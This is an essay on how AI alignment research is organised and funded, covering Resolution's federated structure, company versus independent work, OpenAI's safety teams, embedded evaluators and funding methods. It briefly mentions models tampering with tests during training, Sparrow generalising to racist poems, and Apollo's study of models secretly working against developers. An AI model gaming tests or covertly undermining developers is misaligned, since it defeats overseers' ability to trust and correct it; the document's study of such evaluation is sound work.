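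Some of the recruits would apparently have moved anyway. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK AI Security Institute to return to the Bay Area for family reasons. But several of his colleagues on the Institute's alignment team also joined Resolution.

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after founding the evaluator Apollo Research. He thought the field had a lot of unused talent and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb it, though he admitted that having just started an organisation biased him towards this view. Resolution is growing fast enough to address his concern about speed. But it hired many of its first 30 staff from other alignment groups, so it has added fewer people to the field than it employs, and most of the unused talent Hobbhahn had in mind is still looking for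 work.

A merged organisation does need fewer managers and operations staff, who are also scarce. Six separate organisations need six people to run them and six to handle payroll, contracts and offices. Resolution also needs research directors, but only one head of operations. However, it advertised on Astral Codex Ten for a chief operating officer who had, for example, taken a research nonprofit from 20 staff to 200. Very few people have done that, and a small organisation can manage with someone less experienced.

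### A federation of small teams

Resolution hopes that what it calls a federated structure will let a large organisation keep the focus, strong leadership and easy coordination that it thinks make small teams succeed. A handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, will each run a team and have substantial autonomy over its direction, culture and hiring.

If 60 people formed six teams of ten, each including its director, each team would contain 45 pairs of people, or 270 in all. The six directors would form another 15 pairs with one another.

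| Arrangement of 60 people | Pairs who have to keep in touch |
|---|---|
| One team | 1,770 |
| Six teams of ten, with directors in contact | 285 |
| Six teams of ten, with no contact between teams | 270 |
| Thirty organisations of two | 30 |

The federation needs 16% as many links as a single team. If each linked pair talks for half an hour a week, the load is manageable, since an ordinary member would spend 4.5 hours talking to colleagues and a director 7 hours, plus the time spent with Irving.

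But those 285 links leave out 1,485 pairs of people on different teams, and Resolution's main reason for existing is that different research areas will interact. If ideas travel only through the directors, a researcher with something useful for a person on another team tells their own director, who tells the other team's director, who tells that person. If each step conveys the idea accurately 80% of the time, it arrives intact 51% of the time. At 50% per step, that falls to about 13%. Six independent organisations whose directors met every week would share ideas just as well.

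So a federation is better than six separate organisations near each other only if its members regularly talk to people on other teams without going through their directors. A shared building in Berkeley will help, as would joint projects or spending a few months on another team. If, after two years, most of Resolution's papers have authors from only one team, the merger will have produced little of the interaction that justified it.

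The agent foundations team shows how much disagreement the structure allows. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that he was joining with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue the theoretical tradition that began at MIRI. Gillen thinks their work, like most other safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying it a higher priority. He is also unsure how much AI will speed up the team's research, though they joined partly to try it. He worries that automating research might help make AI more capable, and says that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else at Resolution. The team also plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, which Resolution hadn't intended to do when it launched.

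These five would probably not fit into a company with one research plan. They also make up a large part of a tiny speciality. If they later decide that Resolution is doing harm, they can leave, but they would need a new funder, and the other teams would keep the shared tools and computing.

Autonomy is easy to grant while there is plenty of money. The new chief operating officer will help Irving decide how to divide the money among the research lines, and a director who can choose a team's projects but not its budget has less freedom than the head of a small nonprofit, who can at least apply to other funders. Resolution could protect its directors by promising each a fixed budget for two or three years, but it could then no longer move money quickly to whatever is working, which is supposed to be one advantage of a large organisation.

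Some theorists will stay outside Resolution anyway. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a separate nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety precisely and then invent mechanisms with provable guarantees, as cryptographers did for secret messages. Resolution is also interested in guarantees, so a funder might see duplication. But Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Two groups that choose their definitions separately can compare them, whereas groups that merge early might settle on one without noticing what it leaves out.

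### Do small teams have newer ideas?

The best-known evidence on team size is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, using a citation-based measure of disruption that Lin and colleagues later applied to remote teams.

Disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software as teams grew from 1 to 50 people. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of topic explained little of the difference in disruption, and that most of it appeared when they followed the same people from smaller teams to larger ones.

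Important work can score low. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. It scored far below zero because papers that cited it usually cited earlier work as well, yet the research contributed to a Nobel Prize. Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both kinds of team.

Later critics doubt that the measure is reliable. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointed out that a paper's score falls as its reference list gets longer, regardless of its content. If a later paper has a 1% chance of citing any given reference on the list, its chance of citing at least one is 18% for a list of 20 and 39% for a list of 50, so the paper with the longer list looks less disruptive. After they adjusted for such differences, the link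 between team size and disruption was very small, and it reversed above about eight authors.

The finding is therefore weak support for keeping alignment organisations small. It also concerns the size of the team behind each paper, and a laboratory with a thousand employees can publish papers by two people. For Resolution, it would be a reason to keep each project small and let researchers choose their own collaborators, which the federated structure permits.

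The distinction between new ideas and their development is more useful than the numbers. Resolution says that several nonprofits work on alignment theory and that none has yet changed how companies train their largest models. If that is the problem, the field has ideas but lacks the engineers and computing to test them at scale, and large teams do that sort of work well. For agent foundations, where researchers are still looking for the right concepts, a few people with time to think may be enough. Gillen's team of five is already roughly the right size for that, with or without the organisation around it.

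### Organisations built for one job

Focused research organisations are an alternative to both a small permanent group and a large one with many projects. Each employs a full-time team for a limited period to remove one bottleneck that holds back a whole field. *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), by ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, says they suit problems that are too applied for universities, too broad for a company or too complex for scattered grants.

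The nonprofit Convergent Research had launched ten focused research organisations in the United States before it started its first two in Britain in April 2026, with money from ARIA. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope system that can track the connections between brain cells in living animals. The two British organisations together cost less than the Alignment Project that Irving's former team ran.

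ARIA funds the model and so has an interest in it. It reports no results from the ten American organisations. Its main historical example, the Human Genome Project, was a 13-year international effort, which makes it better evidence for coordination and a clear goal than for a single employer.

The form is hard to use for most alignment research because it needs a clear goal. Meridial's staff know what the microscope has to do, whereas Resolution's researchers don't know which of their approaches will work. Resolution's list of research areas is also still open, so a founder who had to name one bottleneck in advance might easily pick the wrong one. A time limit does have advantages, because it returns scarce senior people to the field and stops a project from continuing only because it employs people. But if superintelligence is a few years away, nearly every alignment project has a time limit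 anyway.

Alignment does have some well-defined jobs that many groups need done but none wants to do alone. Two examples are maintaining a large collection of deliberately misaligned models for testing detection methods, and running a secure computing centre where outside researchers can study unreleased models. A focused organisation could do either job with engineers and operations staff, mostly from outside the small pool of senior alignment researchers. The computing centre would also give small groups much of the security that Resolution gets from its size, if the AI companies were willing to trust it.

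## Working inside AI companies or outside them

An outside group needs an AI company's trust before it can study the company's unreleased models. Researchers who take a job at the company avoid that problem but give up some control over what they study and what they can say in public. The field's four kinds of employer compare roughly as follows.

| | AI company | Nonprofit | University | Government institute |
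|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | Unreleased models and the training process | Public models, and more by agreement | Mostly public models | Some testing before release, by agreement |
| Computing power | The most, but product teams compete for it | What its grants can buy | Usually the least | What its budget can buy |
| Pay | $350,000–500,000 in recent adverts, sometimes plus equity | Usually lower | Usually much lower | Usually much lower |
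| Choice of topic | Within the company's priorities | Within what funders will support | Widest for tenured professors | Within the government's priorities |
| Publishing bad news | With the company's approval | Free, unless an access agreement limits it | Free, unless an access agreement limits it | Within government rules and access agreements |

In October 2026, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo described adverts in which Anthropic offered $350,000–500,000 a year for alignment research and OpenAI offered $380,000–500,000, plus equity, for research on safeguards against extreme risks. Both ranges start above the $300,000 assumed earlier for the yearly cost of a researcher, including computing and overheads. A nonprofit with $10 million a year could employ 33 people at that cost. If it paid salaries of $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's range, it could employ 23 and would have almost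 nothing left for computing. Equity gives employees a financial interest in the company's success, which may make them slower to criticise it.

How much the companies' computing power matters depends on the research. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small open models for about half an hour at a time on one GPU, a setup many universities could afford. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says a company is the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) or complete access to the internals of the most capable models.

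### What a company job offers

Company researchers can watch a model's behaviour develop during training. If the model starts to tamper with tests halfway through, they can look up which tasks rewarded the tampering, change those tasks and retrain the model. An outsider usually gets only the finished model and has to guess what went wrong.

Company researchers' findings also reach products more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Resolution calls this today's primary alignment technique and says Irving played an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. No alignment theory nonprofit has yet had a comparable effect.

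Being close to product decisions matters more as companies release models faster. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to influence models and launches earlier. If an outside group takes three months to publish a warning, the company may have already replaced the model.

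### Why Resolution stayed outside

Resolution's founders acknowledged that joining a company would have given them access to models, good security and a view of training. They gave two reasons for staying independent. They may find only obstacles to aligning superintelligence, and they think it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also think that most company safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. A company might promise to let them try something else, but they expect that they would be drawn into urgent work on current models. They worry that the same thing could happen at Resolution.

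Irving came to this view gradually. In 2024 he told TIME that companies couldn't easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to, but he still thought most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside them. He now calls that a bad take. He says company researchers do the work their employer is best placed to do, then come to believe it is the most important work. He also blames shared culture and some groupthink.

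Researchers may also sort themselves by how optimistic they are. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in about 2018, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were both at OpenAI, they already disagreed about whether a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew more capable. Amodei expected that it would. Irving doubted it, and his doubts now rest partly on what he later saw at DeepMind. A model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was much weaker than current models, so this is limited evidence about superintelligence. But if researchers who share Irving's doubts tend to leave the companies, those who stay will agree with one another more, whether or not they are right.

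No company researcher seems to have answered Resolution directly, though company leaders have made the opposite case in other contexts. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in May 2024 for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and said that empirical understanding could show how to proceed. If they are right, researchers learn how models fail in practice by doing urgent work on current models, and being drawn into that work is an advantage.

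There is also evidence that company researchers can be frank. Evan Hubinger published his essay calling alignment a hard, unsolved problem while working at Anthropic. But it is easier to say that the whole field has a problem than to publish evidence that your employer's next product is unsafe.

Irving says Anthropic tries to give its models good character, with a few fixed rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. But he thinks all the leading companies plan to combine some character training with models that help supervise themselves and a lot of monitoring. Their plans could therefore all fail for the same reason. Independence seems most valuable for researchers who doubt that this combination will work, and least valuable for those who want to improve it, because they need to see it in use.

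### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies and universities study different things. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sort them into eight topics. They divided credit for each paper according to its authors' institutions, so a company with two of the four authors got credit for half a paper.

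Company safety papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people are using a product. Dividing their counts by all the generative AI papers from each group gives these shares:

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
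|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 9 papers (0.6%) | 53 papers (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, addiction, sycophancy and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All the high-risk subjects, including some not listed here | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, but universities hardly do better. The share of papers about accuracy was twice as large at companies as at universities. The study's keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and the study left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which describe many of the risks.

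Someone who wants more alignment research has little reason to object to companies concentrating on it. Resolution argues that companies try too few approaches to alignment, but the study's eight topics are too broad to show whether that is true. The study provides better evidence about influence. Company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, although some of the difference may reflect interest in the companies' famous models.

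Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that both groups published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If a researcher joins a company for its influence, fewer people outside it may therefore be able to read the results.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI founded its Superalignment team to find out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Ten months later both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

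In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never got close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

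One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the computing power secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total. That total could have been spread evenly, at 5 units a year, or provided mostly at the end, with 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 units would be 20% of its computing power in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth.

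The team also depended on one person's standing in the company. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it computing power. Most thought the shortage got worse after that, though one said it had existed from the start.

Leike complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI explained that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Chen made a similar argument in 2026, and it may be a good reason to spread safety staff across a company. But it doesn't explain why the team had been short of computing power while it existed.

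Staff who left OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because they had to sign agreements that allowed the company to take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he would change the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company.

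Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Schulman went to Anthropic. Closing a team breaks up a group that had learned to work together, though its members may stay in the field.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI still does alignment research, but it keeps reorganising its safety staff. Its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the second moved to a healthcare team as an intern, and a spokesperson said several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

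In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite the name, the team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone, so its closure provides little evidence about alignment research.

In a more serious dispute in October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. They denied it and said OpenAI had punished them for putting safety first. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with one of them, METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*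 (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders can't check either account. Whichever is right, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less, and outside evaluators will learn less.

OpenAI's troubles are unusually public, so it may not be much worse than its competitors. Mint reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

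### Outside homes close too

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, a month before Superalignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it was one of the two places where most early alignment research happened. It had no products to sell, but it belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

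The institute lasted 19 years, and its staff had more than three years after the hiring freeze to look for other jobs. More of its work also survives, because anyone can still read its papers. When a company closes a team, it keeps the unpublished code, data and results, and former employees who want to continue the work may have to start again.

The UK AI Security Institute remains open, but in 2026 its alignment team lost several senior people to Resolution. Irving left too, though he calls the institute his favourite job so far and planned to keep advising it. He says that its research often informs policy directly and that friction with the rest of government has fallen. His departure is therefore poor evidence that governments can't support good research, though it does show how much a small team depends on a few people, whoever employs them.

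The researchers who joined Resolution can continue much the same work with more money, so the field may have lost little, but the government has lost people who could explain that work to ministers.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators employed by other organisations work inside the companies. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had given outsiders early versions of its models to test, but embedded evaluators can also examine how a company trains and monitors its models.

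METR had already tried a short version of this in February and March 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, which helps readers judge how far to trust a report with missing passages.

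Negotiations over longer arrangements were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it hides. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three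 levels of access:

1. Evaluators do a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at this level.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
3. Evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second level. METR is at this level.

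OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
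| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

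In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the agreements fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read staff discussions on Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

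Both companies also choose their evaluators, so a group that writes a harsh report may worry about being invited back. One proposal in the negotiations would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, METR would need 24 people to place six at each of the four companies from its pilot, instead of one team that moved between them. It would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experienced researchers as everyone else.

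Embedded evaluators get much of the access that company employees have, while keeping some of an outsider's freedom to publish bad news. That partly meets Resolution's first concern but does little for the second, because the evaluators examine models built by the company's own methods and aren't asked to develop different methods. A theorist who wanted to try a new form of debate at full scale would need another kind of agreement, which provided computing time for experiments the company hadn't requested.

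## Dividing money among research approaches

Someone has to decide whether a new form of debate should get computing time that a more promising approach could use. Funding only the top-ranked approach can be a mistake even if the ranking is right, because the hundredth person working on that approach may add less than the first person working on the second-best.

### Why some people should work on the weaker approach

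In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have revealed the structure, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". Their choices were individually sensible but left the community without a backup.

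Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move a continent. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. They may have been unreasonable as individuals, but geology was better off for having them, since the continents do move.

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach A or approach B. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is:

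A: 0.5(1 − e^(−n/50))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−n/50))

With unlimited staff, A would succeed half the time and B three times in ten. Each extra person adds less than the one before. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on the split as follows:

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
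| 100 | 0 | 43.2% | 0% | 43.2% |
| 90 | 10 | 41.7% | 5.4% | 44.9% |
| 70 | 30 | 37.7% | 13.5% | 46.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 31.6% | 19.0% | 44.6% |
| 30 | 70 | 22.6% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

Moving 30 people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by about 5.6 percentage points and gives B a 13.5% chance. Because B is needed only when A fails, B adds about 8.4 points to the overall chance of success, for a net gain of just under 3 points. That gain is modest, but the funder can get some of it without finding the exact split, since any division that leaves between 43 and 99 people on A is better than putting everyone there.

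The benefit disappears in a small community. On these curves, if there were only 40 researchers, all of them should work on A. Kitcher found more generally that dividing the work helps when there are many workers, when an approach needs few of them to make progress, or when the approaches are about equally promising.

Kitcher also considered approaches that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. A researcher who switches to one alone wastes the effort, so nobody switches, even if ten people moving together would help. His remedy was for the head of a laboratory to change direction and take the students along. A funder can do the same with one grant large enough for a whole team.

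The case for splitting depends heavily on the table's assumption that whether A can work is independent of whether B can. If A and B can never both work, because they rely on contradictory assumptions, the 70/30 split gives a 51% chance of success. If B can work only when A can too, the same split gives 41%, which is worse than putting everyone on A. A funder who pays for ten variations on one method is therefore not hedging much. For hedging, the number of projects matters less than Christiano's point that most current alignment work falls into three families, each with a common way of failing.

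### Credit for being first

Kitcher thought selfish scientists might divide themselves among approaches better than high-minded ones. Suppose there is a prize for success, and everyone working on the winning approach has an equal chance of getting it. A researcher may then prefer a less crowded approach, even if it is less likely to work. In the example, people would keep moving until 81 were on A and 19 on B, when nobody could gain by switching. The community's chance of success would be 45.8%, almost as high as with the best possible split.

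Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this idea to explain why science gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even when others were close behind. He argued that this rule benefits society by how it divides researchers among approaches. It sends more people to the stronger approach than a scheme that rewards researchers according to how much they raise their own approach's chance of success, and Strevens considered the resulting division closer to the best one. In the example here, the alternative scheme would put 63 people on A and 37 on B, and the community would do about as well as under the priority rule.

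These results assume that every researcher knows both curves and how many people are working on each approach. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) relaxed this assumption in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most worked on the harder project, which was the right division for a community that large. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easier one, and when they could see even less, nobody worked on the harder one.

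The crowding comes partly from how the simulation works, because scientists ignored colleagues they couldn't see instead of estimating how many there were. Muldoon and Weisberg answered that a real scientist's acquaintances are a biased sample, because people mostly know others who work on similar things. They also let the scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were, which misplaced between 1% and 12% of the 500, always towards the easier project. They concluded that rewarding only the first discoverer would make the crowding worse.

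Alignment researchers probably know more than most scientists about who is working on what, since the field is small and discusses its work in public. But employers rely on recommendations from a few trusted researchers, so someone who joins an unpopular approach may lose a recommendation long before the work could earn them any credit. Funders can offset this disincentive by paying for the unpopular work directly.

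### If nobody knows the curves

Nobody can draw these curves for debate or interpretability, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that the curves describe anything real. In their view, a project rests on either good or bad assumptions, and a figure such as 30% only describes what people would bet on it. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning was once thought to release, had no chance of discovering how chemical reactions work, however many of them tried. Kitcher had earlier replied to a similar worry by arguing that scientists already judge that too many people use a method, or that it needs more people to have a chance, and that the curves put numbers on such judgements.

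Uncertainty about B is a weaker objection than it looks. Suppose the funder thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. With a 70/30 split, the chance of at least one success is 40% if the limit is 10% and 52% if it is 50%. The average is 46%, the same as if the funder knew the limit was 30%.

Uncertainty also makes a cheap test valuable. If a test could show which limit was correct before the researchers chose, the funder would put everyone on A in the bad case and split them evenly in the good case, which would raise the average chance of success to 48%. No real test is free or perfectly reliable, but this is a good reason to start an unfamiliar approach with a small grant and decide later whether to expand it, provided the funder is willing to stop funding it.

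### Large grants or small ones

A funder who has settled on several approaches still has to choose between a few large grants and many small ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed the research on this choice in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020), screening 3,567 articles and examining 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies also found that as grants got larger, extra money improved research performance less or not at all.

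If doubling a grant raises a team's output by only 50%, two teams with £500,000 each produce a third more than one team with £1 million. But this compares average output, which most of the studies measured in papers and citations, and a project that changes a field may score little higher on those measures than a competent one. The number of arguments on each side is also poor evidence, because academics wrote them and most academics would gain from spreading the money more widely.

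Funders also tend to give large grants to researchers who were already productive, which should make large grants look better than they are. The evidence of diminishing returns is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias. On the other hand, large grants often pay for expensive work, such as clinical trials, that yields few papers per pound.

Which research funding looks more effective can depend on the measure used. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agency's grants to universities were better value for producing papers and citations, but its in-house research led more effectively to clinical use. Alignment has no agreed equivalent of clinical use, so a funder could collect plenty of evidence that small grants produce more papers without learning which grants make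 AI systems safer.

The review's conclusion seems most useful for theory and small experiments, where one or two people can finish a project. It has little relevance to training large models, for which a small grant may buy nothing useful. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier, £50,000 funds one researcher for less than three months.

### How funders choose

Most of the money in alignment goes through expert grantmakers, who look for projects, question the applicants and often help to design the work. In 2025 three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team handled more than $140 million in grants, or about $47 million each. This method is best for large, complicated grants to people the investigators can get to know. It typically fails good researchers whom nobody recognises, who wait for months or never apply. The investigators also repeat any error of judgement with every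 applicant.

An open call lets a funder find researchers it doesn't already know. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund, which accepts proposals from universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. It also gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and other systems that society depends on, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Open calls waste a great deal of applicants' time. They also tend to attract proposals written to fit the call, and a researcher whose idea falls outside its wording has to present the idea as something else or not apply.

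Regranting passes the decision to people who already know the researchers. Manifund, a website for charitable funding, raised about $2.25 million for AI safety regranting in 2025 and gave each regrantor a budget to spend independently. Regrantors can fund a small project within days. But they may fund their friends, and a bad project needs only one supporter to get money. If ten regrantors each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%.

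The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI, uses panels of recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars would do at each organisation, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. A program then allocates money for each recommender in turn, wherever that recommender estimated it would do the most good, and the donors make the final decisions. An organisation that one recommender rates highly and the others overlook can still get a grant, whereas an average of their scores might have ruled it out. But the recommenders have only a month or two to assess many applicants, so they may favour organisations they already know.

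Unusual proposals are hard to assess under any of these systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, Scott Alexander describes Bicameral Labs, which stood out in the latest Lightcone Commons grant round and wants to build AI that can't be conscious. Its founder, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, thinks such systems would have no moral grounds for putting their own interests before ours. Alexander counted three sketchy plans, all facing immense obstacles, and took the project seriously mainly because Hoel is clever and hard-working. Judging the applicant may be the best anyone can do with a very new idea, but it favours people whose work the reviewer has read for years.

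Funders pay prizes after the work is done. In early 2022 ARC offered up to $50,000 for ways to make a model report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. None solved the problem, and 141 earned nothing. That risk was acceptable for a few weekends of thought, but few people could afford to work for a year without knowing whether they would be paid. Prizes therefore suit short projects or teams that already have money.

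Funders can choose among good proposals by lottery instead of assuming that reviewers can rank them all. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is workable and potentially transformative, and the council draws the winners at random from those that pass. Lotteries save reviewers' time and give unfashionable ideas a fair chance, but the stronger proposals in the draw are no more likely to win than the weaker ones. A bold proposal that reviewers reject at the start also never enters the draw. No large alignment funder seems to use a lottery, though it would be an easy way to choose among proposals on which reviewers disagree.

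### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the field's largest experiment in spreading money over many teams. The Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The call focused on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to (control) and how to design systems that don't try in the first place (alignment). The Institute encouraged applications from people who had never considered the subject.

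Applicants had six weeks to apply, and the timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If the Institute kept to its timetable, it had to assess over 110 applications a day.

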